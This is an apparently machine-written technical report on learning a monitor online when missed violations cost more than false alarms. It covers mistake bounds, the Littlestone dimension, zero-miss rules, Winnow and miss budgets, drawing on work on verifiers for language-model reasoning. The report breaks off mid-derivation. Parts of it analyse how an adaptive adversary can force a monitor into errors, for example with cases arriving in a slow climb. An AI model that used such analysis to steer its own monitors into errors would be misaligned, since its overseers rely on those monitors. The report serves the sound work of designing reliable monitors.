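# Learning a Monitor Online When a Missed Violation Costs More Than a False Alarm

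## The two errors of a monitor that learns as it works

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies programs which predict one case at a time and receive the right answer after each prediction. These programs learn as they predict, with no separate training phase. A monitor fits this description. It may watch payments, messages or the actions of an AI system, and it flags apparent violations while somebody corrects its mistakes.

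The monitor can err in two ways. A *miss* is a violation that it lets pass, and a *false alarm* is a safe case that it flags. The two seldom do equal harm. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, which are programs that check a language model's reasoning step by step. It argues that a system that accepts a faulty step may build on it, whereas a system that rejects a sound step can simply ask the model to try again. The theory of online learning nevertheless began with a single count that weighs every error equally, and separate counts of misses and false alarms are easiest to understand as a correction to it.

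### The protocol

Each round runs as follows.

1. A case arrives.
2. The monitor predicts 1 (it flags the case) or 0 (it lets the case pass).
3. The monitor learns the true label: 1 for a violation, 0 for a safe case.
4. The monitor updates, and the next round begins.

This is essentially the order of events that Littlestone (1988) set out for learning from examples in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. Step 3 makes the strong assumption that somebody tells the monitor the truth about every case, including the ones it let pass. If people review only what the monitor flags, the problem becomes a harder one called apple tasting (you learn whether an apple is good only by biting it). For that setting, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a bound on errors that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of cases, and the bound is tight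 for some classes of rules. With full feedback, the number of errors can stay finite even over an endless run of cases. This report assumes full feedback from here on.

The protocol doesn't restrict which cases arrive or in what order, and Littlestone lets an adversary choose both. This matters because a monitor often watches something that reacts to it. A fraudster whose large transfer is flagged, for example, tries several small ones next. Balcan and colleagues consider a similar loop, in which a language model rewrites a step that the verifier rejects, so the verifier's verdicts change what it sees next. Earlier statistical work on such verifiers assumed that problems and reasoning came from one fixed distribution. Balcan and colleagues point out that its guarantee no longer holds once the model responds to feedback with reasoning unlike what came before. A guarantee that holds for every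 sequence of cases also covers sequences that depend on the monitor's earlier verdicts.

A guarantee that general cannot be an error rate. As Littlestone explains, the adversary can repeat one familiar case as often as it likes before presenting cases the monitor has not yet learned to classify. A monitor could run for a year without an error and then make six in an afternoon. The theory therefore bounds the total number of errors over the monitor's lifetime. A bound of ten errors holds whether the monitor sees a thousand cases or a billion, and it does not limit when the errors occur.

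### Candidate rules and the cutoff example

No bound on errors is possible unless the labels are restricted, because the adversary could declare every prediction wrong. In the usual setup, the monitor starts with a set H of *candidate rules*, each a possible definition of a violation that assigns 0 or 1 to every case. The sequence of labelled cases must be *realizable*, meaning that at least one rule in H agrees with all of its labels. The adversary doesn't have to choose a rule in advance, as long as some rule in H still fits every label it has given. The *version space* is the set of candidate rules that agree with every label so far, and a *mistake bound* is a limit on the number of errors over any realizable sequence, whatever its length and whoever picks it.

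Realizability is a lot to ask. It excludes a single mislabelled case as well as a true definition that nobody thought to put in H. (What happens without it is a matter for later.)

In the example used throughout, every case has a risk score, a whole number from 1 to 1,023. A case is a violation if its score is at least c, an unknown cutoff. The cutoff can be any whole number from 1, which makes every case a violation, to 1,024, which makes none a violation, so there are 1,024 candidate rules.

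The version space in this example is always a run of consecutive cutoffs. If a is the highest score known to be safe and b is the lowest known to be a violation, the b − a cutoffs from a + 1 to b are still possible. At the start, a = 0 and b = 1,024. If the monitor has learnt that a case scoring 300 was safe and one scoring 700 was a violation, it can classify every score up to 300 as safe and every score from 700 upwards as a violation, so it can err only on scores in between.

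### The majority vote

The simplest good strategy is for the monitor to predict the label that most rules in the version space assign to each case, then discard every rule that disagrees with the true label. Littlestone calls this the halving algorithm and notes that the idea was older.

Its mistake bound takes a few lines to prove. Whenever the monitor errs, at least half of the surviving rules voted for the wrong label, and the monitor now strikes all of them. After M errors at most |H|/2^M rules survive. The adversary must leave at least one rule standing, since the sequence is realizable, so |H|/2^M ≥ 1, which is to say

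M ≤ log₂|H|.

In the cutoff example, the monitor makes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 errors in total. With a class of a million rules, it makes at most 19. Littlestone observes that the argument also works if the monitor strikes out rules only after an error. The bound does not account for computation. The monitor has to consult every surviving rule on every case, which is infeasible for many classes of practical interest.

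For some classes, log₂|H| is far above the number of mistakes the majority vote can make. Suppose there are 1,024 cases and 1,024 rules, and each rule flags a different case as a violation and clears the rest. The formula again gives a bound of ten mistakes, but the majority vote errs at most once. Nearly all the rules vote "safe" on any given case, and if that vote is wrong, only one rule is left. Littlestone uses this result to show that the number of rules is the wrong measure of how hard a class is to learn.

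### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

The right measure is based on the adversary's options. A *mistake tree* is a plan for an adversary who wants an error in every round. Each branching point holds a case to present, with one edge for each label the adversary might then announce. A class *shatters* the tree if every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class, so the adversary can follow any path without breaking its promise of realizability.

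Here is a three-level tree for a smaller version of the cutoff problem, with scores 1 to 7 and cutoffs 1 to 8. V marks the edge for "violation" and S marks the edge for "safe".

```
                        score 4
                 V /              \ S
             score 2              score 6
            V /   \ S            V /   \ S
       score 1   score 3    score 5   score 7
       V /  \ S  V /  \ S   V /  \ S  V /  \ S
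cutoff  1    2    3    4     5    6    7    8
```

Suppose the adversary presents score 4 and the monitor flags it. The adversary announces "safe", moves right and presents score 6. The monitor lets it pass, so the adversary announces "violation" and presents score 5. The monitor flags it, and the adversary announces "safe". The monitor has made three errors in three rounds, and all three labels agree with a cutoff of 6. Any other set of predictions would have led to a different cutoff with the same number of errors. The adversary can therefore force these three errors on any deterministic monitor, meaning one whose prediction follows entirely from what it has seen.

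The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters, where complete means that every path has the same length. Eight cutoffs give 3. The full example has a tree of the same shape with score 512 at the top, ten levels and 1,024 endpoints, so its dimension is at least 10; and since the majority vote never errs more than ten times, it is exactly 10. The class in which each rule condemns a single case has dimension 1. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, state the same quantity as a recursion. Writing L(H) for the dimension, and H₀ and H₁ for the rules that call a case x safe or a violation,

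L(H) = the largest value, over all cases x, of 1 + min{L(H₀), L(H₁)},

with L = −1 for an empty class. The adversary looks for the case that leaves it a rich class whichever way the monitor goes.

Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* uses the Littlestone dimension to choose predictions. On a case x, it splits the version space into the rules that output 0 and the rules that output 1, then predicts the label whose part has the higher dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the part with the lower dimension remains, which is the easier one to learn.

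Suppose the version space has dimension d. The two parts cannot both have dimension d, because attaching a tree of depth d to each side of x would then give a shattered tree of depth d + 1. At least one part therefore has dimension d − 1 or less. An error always leaves the monitor with the part of lower dimension, so each error reduces the dimension by at least one. When the dimension reaches zero, the surviving rules agree on every case and the errors stop. The algorithm therefore makes at most L(H) errors, which is also the number that an adversary can use the tree to force from any deterministic monitor.

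An example from Littlestone, with nine rules and eight cases, shows how the Standard Optimal Algorithm differs from a majority vote. Five of the rules each flag a different single case. The other four all flag a sixth case, and each gives a different combination of verdicts on the last two. When the sixth case arrives, the majority vote is five to four for letting it pass. If that is an error, the four remaining rules can still lead to two more, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm flags the case because the four rules are the harder group (dimension 2 against 1), and it never makes more than two errors.

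The dimension also determines which infinite classes a monitor can learn. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, recall that every finite class has dimension at most log₂|H|. Some infinite classes also have a finite dimension, but cutoffs on a continuous scale do not. If the risk score could be any real number, the adversary could keep bisecting the interval of doubt forever and no mistake bound would exist, so it matters that the scores in the example are whole numbers.

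The exact match also does not extend to monitors that flip coins. If the adversary cannot foresee the flips, the expected number of errors can fall below the Littlestone dimension, though never below half of it. Filmus and colleagues show that the lowest expected number of errors a monitor can guarantee is half the average length of a random walk down a shattered tree, using the tree that makes this average largest. For the 1,024 cutoffs, this is five. The monitors below are deterministic unless stated otherwise.

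### Ten errors of which kind?

Ten errors is thus the best possible guarantee for the cutoff example if a miss and a false alarm count equally.

In Littlestone's formulation, both algorithms predict 0 on a tie. Suppose the adversary presents a case with score 512. Half of the 1,024 cutoffs flag it, so the vote ties and the monitor lets it pass. The adversary then announces that it was a violation, which leaves cutoffs 1 to 512. The same thing happens when the adversary presents scores 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 in turn: each vote ties, and the monitor passes a violation. The monitor makes ten errors, the optimal number, and all of them are misses.

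The obvious repair is to flag on ties. Under the same kind of attack from the other end, with safe scores of 512, 768, 896 and so on up to 1,023, the monitor now makes ten false alarms and no misses, which is far better for most purposes. But the repair barely helps against an adversary who adapts to it. The adversary can open with 511 instead of 512. Only 511 of the 1,024 cutoffs flag that score, so the monitor lets it pass and misses a violation. Next comes 255, which 255 of the remaining 511 cutoffs flag, then 127, and so on down to 1. The monitor misses nine violations in total, one fewer than without the tie-break.

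The same problem arises in the class where each rule classifies exactly one case as a violation. A majority vote that passes on ties makes at most one error on this class, but that error is always a miss, because the monitor passes every case until the violation has happened. A mistake bound of 1 is therefore little comfort if a miss means that a patient dies.

The two errors need separate counts. M+ is the number of false alarms, where the monitor wrongly predicts 1, and M− is the number of misses, where it wrongly predicts 0. The sign refers to the monitor's prediction, not the true label. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, separated the two kinds of error to analyse apple tasting and gave a strategy for trading one kind against the other. Littlestone and Long (1993), in *On-Line Learning with Linear Loss Constraints*, then studied the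 pair (M+, M−) itself and described an optimal general-purpose algorithm for a learner that must keep the pair within a given constraint.

Readers who go to the sources will find the same two errors under several names, and some of the names collide.

| Error | Count | Apple tasting | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss: a violation the monitor let pass | M− | false rejection | soundness mistake |
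| False alarm: a safe case the monitor flagged | M+ | false acceptance | completeness mistake |

"Accept" is the most confusing term because it has opposite meanings in apple tasting and verification. In apple tasting, accepting an instance means predicting 1, which for a monitor means flagging it. A verifier that accepts a reasoning step answers YES and lets the step pass. For the same reason, Balcan and colleagues call a soundness mistake a false positive, since YES is their positive answer. In this report 1 means "flag", so a false positive is a false alarm.

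The results of Balcan and colleagues also apply to a monitor that judges one case at a time, although their verifiers are given a whole chain of reasoning and must name the first faulty step. A verifier makes a soundness mistake if it names a step too late and a completeness mistake if it names one too early. Balcan and colleagues prove that an algorithm for the whole chain can be converted into one that judges a single step after a correct beginning, with the same bounds on both kinds of error, under the mild condition that some step exists which every candidate verifier would reject. The reverse conversion does not need this condition.

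With two counts, a guarantee is a pair of numbers. In the cutoff example, the majority vote guarantees that M+ + M− ≤ 10 but places almost no limit on how the errors are split. A designer who is worried about misses will also want to require that M− be zero or at most some budget k, or to count each miss as C false alarms.

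## Never missing a violation, and what it costs in false alarms

The strictest of these requirements is that M− stay at zero on every realizable sequence, however long. The *zero-miss rule* meets it for any class H by flagging a case whenever at least one candidate rule in the version space flags it.

### The guarantee and its proof

Under realizability, the monitor never misses a violation. At least one candidate fits every label in the sequence, so it is never eliminated. The monitor lets a case pass only when every surviving candidate, including this one, classifies it as safe.

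The false alarms take one more step. Whenever the monitor flags a safe case, at least one surviving candidate flagged it too, and the monitor strikes that candidate on learning the label. At least one candidate must survive to the end, so

M− = 0 and M+ ≤ |H| − 1.

Balcan and colleagues give this argument for a verifier that must never accept a faulty step.

No monitor that guarantees zero misses can raise fewer false alarms than the zero-miss rule on any sequence, though a better algorithm could take less computing time. If a monitor passes a case that some surviving candidate flags, the adversary can label the case a violation, and the sequence stays realizable because that candidate is still consistent with it. The monitor must therefore flag every case that the zero-miss rule flags. Randomizing its decisions doesn't help, because any chance of passing such a case is a chance of a miss.

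The zero-miss rule also needs less feedback than the protocol supplies, because labels for the flagged cases are enough. When the monitor lets a case pass, all surviving candidates label it safe, so learning the true label would eliminate none of them. Helmbold and colleagues allow this same feedback in apple tasting. A bank that reviews only the payments it flags could therefore use the zero-miss rule unchanged. It would need reliable reviewers, though, since a single violation mislabelled as safe can eliminate the true definition and lead to misses (a later section covers wrong labels).

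### Two classes that reach the limit

The bound |H| − 1 is exact for some classes. Balcan and colleagues prove this with the familiar class in which each of N candidates flags a different single case. In their version, a problem has N possible chains of reasoning, exactly one of which is faulty.

The adversary presents new cases one after another. Any unseen case might be the violation, so a monitor that must never miss has to flag it, and the adversary then reveals that it was safe. This rules out only the one candidate that flags that case, so the monitor raises N − 1 false alarms before one candidate remains. With a million cases, it raises 999,999 false alarms to avoid the one miss that majority vote would make. The next section shows how much a monitor gains on this class if it is allowed that one miss.

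The zero-miss monitor does just as badly in the cutoff example, where a is the highest score known to be safe. The cutoff a + 1 is still possible, so the monitor flags every score above a. The adversary presents safe cases with scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,023. Each score is one above the current a, so the monitor flags it. The monitor raises 1,023 false alarms, while the majority vote makes at most ten errors in total.

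The two classes produce the same number of false alarms in the worst case, but the order of the cases matters more for cutoffs. With one hidden violation, every new safe case causes a false alarm in any order. With cutoffs, a single safe case scoring 1,023 would settle where the cutoff is after one false alarm. The worst order is one in which each safe case scores slightly higher than the last, which can easily happen without an adversary. For example, if the risk score rises with the size of a payment, a firm whose ordinary payments grow a little each month will set off the monitor repeatedly.

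### When caution is cheap

For other classes, |H| − 1 is a large overestimate. Balcan and colleagues give one example based on a generalised river-crossing puzzle, in which a farmer must ferry several items across a river in a small boat and certain items must never be alone together. The verifier must reject the first illegal crossing in a proposed solution, but it isn't given the list of legal crossings. Every possible set of legal crossings is a candidate rule.

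In the familiar version of the river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a boat that holds him and one of them. The farmer and his three items can be distributed over the two banks in 16 ways, which allows 40 possible crossings if we ignore the rules about what can be left together. Any subset of these crossings could be the legal ones, so there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, more than a trillion. The zero-miss verifier doesn't need to enumerate them. It keeps a list of crossings already shown to be legal and flags any other. Each false alarm adds a crossing to the list, so the verifier raises at most 40 of them, which is log₂|H|. Under the puzzle's actual rules the limit is 20, because only 20 of the crossings lead from one safe arrangement to another.

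There are fewer false alarms here because each one rules out more candidates. Half of the surviving candidates leave out the crossing in question, and the verifier rules out all of them at once. In the class with one hidden violation, a false alarm rules out only one candidate.

But 40 is also the fewest total errors that any deterministic verifier can guarantee for this class, even one that is allowed to miss violations. The legality of one crossing gives no information about another, so an adversary can make the verifier wrong once on each of the 40. Requiring the verifier never to miss a violation therefore doesn't increase the worst-case number of errors here.

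Many monitors lie between these extremes. Balcan and colleagues consider plans whose steps need different kinds of check, such as an itinerary in which one check covers hotels and another covers activities. With L separate checks and n candidates for each, the class has n^L members. A zero-miss verifier raises at most (n − 1)L false alarms, because each one rules out a candidate for one of the L checks. Five checks with 100 candidates each give ten billion combinations but at most 495 false alarms. A majority vote would make at most 33 errors, counting both misses and false alarms. The same formula covers the puzzle, which has 40 checks with two candidates each (legal and illegal), and the single hidden violation, which is one check with N candidates.

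### Elimination and Winnow

Monitors often look for warning signs. Suppose that each case has or lacks each of n features, and that a case is a violation if it has any of k particular features. The monitor has to learn which k features those are. For example, a message might be a violation if it contains a password, a card number or a home address (k = 3), and the monitor might start with a thousand candidate features (n = 1,000).

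The *elimination algorithm* starts with a list of all n features and flags any case that has at least one feature on the list. After a false alarm, it removes all of that case's features from the list, since a relevant feature would have made the case a violation. The k relevant features therefore stay on the list, and the monitor never misses a violation. Each false alarm removes at least one irrelevant feature, so there are at most n − k false alarms. This is the zero-miss rule for the class of all 2ⁿ sets of features, but it keeps a list of n features instead of a list of 2ⁿ sets.

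Knowing k in advance would not lower this worst case, because the adversary can present safe cases with one feature each, and any of those features could still be among the k.

Littlestone introduced a very different algorithm, Winnow, for problems in which most features are irrelevant. One version works like this.

1. Give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Flag a case if the weights of its features add up to more than n/2.
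3. After a miss, double the weight of every feature the case had.
4. After a false alarm, set the weight of every feature the case had to zero.

Every missed violation has at least one relevant feature, whose weight then doubles. A weight doubles only if it is at most n/2 beforehand, so it can double at most log₂ n times. Relevant features never appear in safe cases, so their weights never fall to zero. With k relevant features, the monitor therefore misses at most k log₂ n violations.

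The total weight limits the number of false alarms. It starts at n, each miss adds at most n/2, and each false alarm removes more than n/2. Since the total cannot go below zero, there are at most two more false alarms than misses. Together, misses and false alarms number at most 2k log₂ n + 2. Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* gives the same order of growth, k log n, and calls an algorithm attribute-efficient if irrelevant features add this little to its errors.

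With 1,024 features of which three matter, elimination can raise 1,021 false alarms and never misses. Winnow makes at most 62 errors, but as many as 30 of them can be misses. The designer who chooses Winnow avoids nearly a thousand false alarms in the worst case and accepts up to 30 missed violations. (A majority vote over all sets of three features would make at most 27 errors, but it would have to consult more than 178 million candidates on every case.)

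Winnow's advantage also disappears as more features become relevant. With 1,024 features, once 49 or more are relevant, even the guaranteed maximum number of total errors is lower for elimination than for Winnow. Someone who expects many warning signs to be real therefore has little reason to risk Winnow's misses. Winnow compares a weighted sum to a threshold, which makes it a linear rule, and a later section covers these rules.

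### Intersection-closed classes

The river-crossing verifier and the elimination algorithm both work without a list of surviving candidates because their classes are *intersection-closed*. Each candidate has a safe set, which is the set of cases it classifies as safe. A class is intersection-closed if the overlap of any of these safe sets is also the safe set of some candidate in the class. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples, including rectangular boxes and the subspaces of a vector space.

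For these classes, the zero-miss rule becomes the *closure algorithm*, which is older than the work on verifiers. The monitor takes the smallest safe set in the class that contains every case known to be safe, and flags everything outside it. The candidate with this safe set is among the surviving candidates, and it flags everything that any of the others flags. The monitor can therefore store one candidate and change it only after a false alarm.

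For example, a machine might be safe as long as its temperature and pressure each stay within an unknown range. The monitor keeps the smallest rectangle around the safe readings so far, and after each false alarm it stretches the rectangle to include the new reading.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues remark that for an intersection-closed class such as the puzzle's, "the frontier is flat and equal to the optimum log |H|". The frontier is the curve that shows the fewest total errors a monitor can guarantee for each number of permitted misses. If it is flat, permitting misses does not reduce total errors. The frontier is flat for the puzzle, but the cutoff class shows that this is not true of every intersection-closed class. With a cutoff of 300, scores 1 to 299 are safe, and with a cutoff of 700, scores 1 to 699 are safe. The overlap is 1 to 299, which is the safe set for the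 cutoff of 300. For any two cutoffs, the overlap is the safe set of the lower one, so the class is intersection-closed. Yet a monitor for this class can raise 1,023 false alarms when no misses are permitted, compared with ten total errors when they are.

A later lemma in the same paper adds the missing condition that some zero-miss learner for the class makes no more errors than the class's Littlestone dimension. The lemma is correct, but the cutoff class does not meet this condition.

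Each false alarm replaces the monitor's safe set with a strictly larger one from the class, so the number of false alarms cannot exceed the number of steps in the longest chain of nested safe sets. An adversary can force that many by presenting at each step a safe case that belongs to the next set in the chain but not to the previous one. The cutoffs form one chain of 1,024 sets, which has 1,023 steps. Sets of crossings can grow by one crossing at a time, so their longest chain has only 40 steps, even though the class has a trillion members.

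The number of false alarms can be bounded even when the class is infinite. For example, if the safe cases are the vectors in some unknown subspace of a ten-dimensional space, each false alarm adds a dimension to the monitor's safe set, so there can be at most ten false alarms. In a 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues use this method for a verifier whose valid steps lie in a partly hidden subspace.

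| Class | Number of candidates | Intersection-closed? | Worst case with no misses | Fewest total errors if misses are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation among 1,024 cases | 1,024 | no | 1,023 | 1 |
| Cutoffs from 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 | yes | 1,023 | 10 |
| Any of exactly 3 features out of 1,024 | 178,433,024 | no | 1,021 | at most 27 |
| Legal sets among 40 crossings | 2⁴⁰ | yes | 40 | 40 |
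| Subspaces in ten dimensions | infinite | yes | 10 | 10 |

Neither the size of a class nor closure under intersection is enough to tell a designer what zero misses will cost.

### Random cases instead of chosen ones

Some of these totals depend on an adversary choosing the order of the cases, as with the cutoffs. If cases arrive at random instead, caution might cause fewer false alarms. Balcan and colleagues examined this in 2025 for verifiers that train once on a fixed sample. Problems come from an unknown but unchanging distribution, and the learner sees one random correct solution to each problem in the sample and no faulty solutions.

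Their learner keeps every candidate that accepts all the solutions in the sample. It then accepts a new solution only if all of those candidates accept it. This is the zero-miss rule applied to a batch. As long as the true definition is among the candidates, the verifier never accepts a faulty solution to any problem, including problems unlike those in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of correct solutions it wrongly rejects is at most

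(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where m is the number of solutions in the sample.

The sample has to grow with |H| itself because the proof must cover groups of candidates. Suppose the members of a group, taken together, would wrongly reject a share s of correct solutions. The whole group survives the sample only if none of the m solutions falls in that share, which happens with probability (1 − s)^m. But H contains 2^|H| groups, so m must be large enough to make it unlikely that any harmful group survives.

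For 1,024 candidates, 99% confidence and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula gives a requirement of about 71,000 correct solutions. For an ordinary verifier, which may accept faulty solutions as well as reject correct ones, the corresponding bound in the same paper is (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the error rate. At a 1% error rate, this is about 1,150 solutions, but they must include faulty ones with the first faulty step marked. The guarantee is also weaker, since it holds only for a fixed distribution and no longer applies once a language model responds to feedback.

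For some classes, no method can avoid the larger sample. Balcan and colleagues divide the possible solutions to one problem into |H| groups and let each candidate reject exactly one group. This is the same setup as the single hidden violation, with groups in place of cases. Suppose the learner has seen at most |H|/4 correct solutions. To accept at least half of all correct solutions, its verifier must accept some from about |H|/4 groups that the learner has never seen. The faulty group is among them at least one time in three. The learner can avoid this only with a sample proportional to |H|, whatever form its verifier takes. The result depends on the requirement to accept half, because a verifier that rejects everything never accepts a faulty solution.

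Giving the learner more information about each problem helps. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner receives all of them, any departure from those solutions must be an error, so the learner has faulty examples as well as correct ones. Balcan and colleagues show that a number of problems proportional to log|H| is then enough to learn a verifier that accepts every correct solution and rejects every faulty one on all but a small share of new problems.

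Random arrival also greatly reduces false alarms when the monitor is learning a cutoff. The zero-miss monitor raises a false alarm only when a safe case scores higher than every earlier safe case. If safe cases arrive independently from one distribution, each of the first t is equally likely to score highest, so the t-th raises a false alarm with probability at most 1/t. The expected total over the first million safe cases is therefore at most about 14.4 false alarms, whatever the distribution of scores and however many cutoffs there are.

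Intersection-closed classes in general share some of this advantage. Balcan and colleagues show that for a finite intersection-closed class H, the closure algorithm needs a sample that grows only with log|H|. The remark about flat frontiers may come from this result, since it means that a monitor for any such class can avoid all misses with few false alarms when the cases are random. The result does not limit false alarms when the cases arrive in a slow climb.

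## Allowing a fixed number of misses

In the cutoff example, a monitor that must never miss a violation can raise 1,023 false alarms. If it is allowed one miss in total, it can limit its misses and false alarms to 44 combined. With two misses allowed, that number falls to 18.

The number of permitted misses is the *miss budget*, k. The monitor must stay within this budget on every realizable sequence while making as few total errors as possible. With k = 0, it must follow the zero-miss rule. Once k reaches the Littlestone dimension, the budget no longer restricts the monitor, because the Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more errors than that, counting both misses and false alarms. Balcan and colleagues found the best possible total for every budget in between. They adapted a method that Zhang and Chaudhuri devised for programs that may decline to answer (*The Extended Littlestone's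 Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, 2016).

### A mistake tree with two kinds of edge

In an ordinary mistake tree, the two edges from a node count the same, but with a miss budget they count differently. The adversary follows the V edge ("violation") when the monitor has let the case pass, and the S edge ("safe") when the monitor has flagged it, so each V edge is a miss and each S edge is a false alarm. A class shatters the tree under the same condition as before, but the paths may now have different lengths.

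A tree is *(k, m)-difficult* if every path from top to bottom with at most k V edges has at least m edges in all. Paths with more than k V edges can be as short as the adversary likes, since a monitor that keeps to its budget never travels down one. The *SC-Littlestone dimension* of H at budget k, or SC(H, k) for short, is the largest m for which H shatters a (k, m)-difficult tree. If there is no largest m, the dimension is infinite. (SC stands for soundness and completeness, the verifier terms for the two errors.)

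Here is a tree for a small cutoff problem with scores 1 to 6 and cutoffs 1 to 7.

```
                     score 3
                V /           \ S
           score 1             score 5
          V /   \ S          V /     \ S
   cutoff 1    score 2     score 4    score 6
              V /  \ S     V /  \ S   V /  \ S
cutoff         2    3       4    5     6    7
```

Only the leftmost path has fewer than three edges, and it has two V edges, so the tree is (1, 3)-difficult.

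Suppose a monitor allowed one miss lets score 3 pass. The adversary declares a violation, which leaves cutoffs 1, 2 and 3. The monitor has no misses left, so it must flag score 1 and then score 2, and the adversary declares both safe, bringing the total to three errors. If the monitor had flagged score 3 instead, the adversary would have declared it safe and forced two more errors on the right-hand side of the tree. Three is the lowest error limit that a monitor allowed one miss can guarantee on these seven cutoffs. The majority vote makes at most two errors, but both can be misses. The zero-miss rule can make six errors.

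### What the dimension guarantees

Balcan and colleagues prove that SC(H, k) is exactly the best total a deterministic monitor can guarantee. If SC(H, k) = m, then

- some algorithm makes at most k misses, and at most m errors overall, on every realizable sequence;
- for any deterministic monitor that guarantees at most k misses, some realizable sequence forces at least m errors overall.

The second part is easier to prove. The adversary follows a path down a (k, m)-difficult tree that H shatters, just as it does with an ordinary mistake tree, so the monitor errs at every step and the sequence is realizable. The monitor is guaranteed to make at most k misses on any realizable sequence, so at most k of the path's edges are V edges. By the definition of difficulty, the path then has at least m edges, so the monitor makes at least m errors.

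### The algorithm

The algorithm for the first part of the theorem keeps a version space and a count, k, of the misses it is still allowed. When a case arrives, let H₀ be the surviving rules that classify it as safe and H₁ those that flag it.

1. If all the surviving rules agree, predict what they predict.
2. If they disagree and k = 0, flag the case.
3. If they disagree and k is at least 1, compute two numbers. The first is SC(H₀, k), the number of errors an adversary could still force if the monitor flags the case and is wrong. A false alarm leaves the rules in H₀ and does not touch the budget.
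4. The second number is SC(H₁, k − 1), the number an adversary could still force if the monitor lets the case pass and is wrong. A miss leaves the rules in H₁ and uses up one unit of budget.
5. Flag the case if the first number is less than or equal to the second. Otherwise let it pass.
6. When the true label arrives, discard the rules that disagree with it. After a miss, subtract one from k.

The monitor thus picks the prediction that would leave it the easier problem if wrong. The Standard Optimal Algorithm works on the same principle, but in step 4 the monitor also accounts for having one fewer miss left after a miss. Suppose three misses remain and wrongly passing a case would leave a small group of rules. That group may be easy to learn with three misses left but very hard with two, in which case the monitor flags the case.

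The misses stay within budget because the monitor lets a disputed case pass only when it has at least one miss left. To bound the total number of errors, suppose the surviving rules have dimension m at the current budget. The numbers in steps 3 and 4 cannot both be m or more. If they were, the adversary could build a new tree with the current case at the top, a (k, m)-difficult tree under its S edge and a (k − 1, m)-difficult tree under its V edge. Any path in the new tree with at most k V edges would have at least m + 1 edges, so the surviving rules would have dimension m + 1, which contradicts the assumption. The smaller of the two numbers is therefore at most m − 1, and an error always leaves the monitor with that number.

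The same argument works when k = 0, with a small change. The only mistakes the monitor can then make are false alarms, and the adversary needs nothing under the V edge of its new tree because any path through that edge already exceeds the budget. As before, a false alarm lowers the dimension by at least one.

So each error takes at least one off the dimension, and a correct prediction never raises it, because a smaller set of rules cannot shatter a tree that the larger set could not. As with the Standard Optimal Algorithm, the total number of errors is therefore at most the dimension at the start. For a finite class with at least two rules and k of at least 1, the argument amounts to a recursion,

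SC(H, k) = the largest value, over all disputed cases, of 1 + min{SC(H₀, k), SC(H₁, k − 1)},

which differs from the recursion for the Littlestone dimension only in the budgets.

Both parts of the theorem assume a realizable sequence, and the lower bound applies only to deterministic monitors.

### How fast the total falls

For a finite class, the number of rules is enough to bound the SC-Littlestone dimension. The bound comes from counting the paths that a (k, m)-difficult tree must have. Any two paths split at some case, which is labeled "safe" on one path and "violation" on the other, so no rule can agree with both. The class therefore needs at least as many rules as the tree has paths.

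To keep the number of paths low, the adversary should end each one as early as the definition permits, either at its m-th edge or straight after its (k + 1)-th V edge. Write C(m, i) for the number of ways to choose i positions out of m. There are C(m, i) paths with m edges of which exactly i are V edges, for each i from 0 to k. A path that ends with its (k + 1)-th V edge is fixed by where those k + 1 edges fall among the first m steps, which gives C(m, k + 1) more. Hence SC(H, k) is at most the largest m for which

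C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|.

Balcan and colleagues state this bound and refer to Zhang and Chaudhuri for the proof method. The bound gives these totals for two sizes of class.

| Miss budget k | 1,024 rules | 1,000,000 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 44 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 18 | 181 |
| 3 | 12 | 70 |
| 4 | 11 | 42 |
| 5 | 10 | 31 |

With 1,024 rules the bound stays at 10 for every larger budget.

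The first miss does most of the work. With 1,024 rules it removes 979 errors from the worst case, the second removes 26 and the third six. Zhang and Chaudhuri note that the sum of binomial coefficients is at least (m/(k + 1)) raised to the power k + 1, which turns the bound into the simpler

SC(H, k) ≤ (k + 1) |H|^(1/(k+1)).

So the total grows no faster than the number of rules when k = 0, its square root when k = 1, and its cube root when k = 2. The simpler formula is loose, giving 64 instead of 44 for 1,024 rules and one miss.

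A cruder algorithm shows where the square root comes from. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) used it for a program that can answer "I don't know", and it also works for misses. With 1,024 rules and a budget of one miss, the monitor lets a case pass if fewer than 32 surviving rules flag it, and flags it otherwise. Every false alarm before the miss eliminates at least 32 rules, so there can be at most 31 of them. The miss leaves at most 31 rules. From then on the monitor follows the zero-miss rule, which raises at most 30 more false alarms, for a total of at most 61.

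The threshold of 32 balances two risks. With a lower threshold, the monitor would flag cases that few rules classify as violations, so each false alarm would eliminate fewer rules. With a higher one, more rules would remain after the miss, when no more misses are allowed. This version is also more practical because it only needs to count rules, whereas the optimal algorithm has to compute two dimensions for every disputed case. Even counting is too slow for very large classes, and Sayedi and colleagues note that their algorithm becomes inefficient when the number of rules grows exponentially with problem size.

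### Cutoffs are the worst case

Many classes have an SC-Littlestone dimension far below this bound, but cutoff classes do not. Each figure in the table is the exact dimension of a cutoff class of that size. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved the matching result for programs that may abstain, and a short calculation proves it for misses.

Write N(m, k) for the sum C(m, 0) + … + C(m, k + 1). By the usual rule for binomial coefficients, for k of at least 1,

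N(m, k) = N(m − 1, k) + N(m − 1, k − 1).

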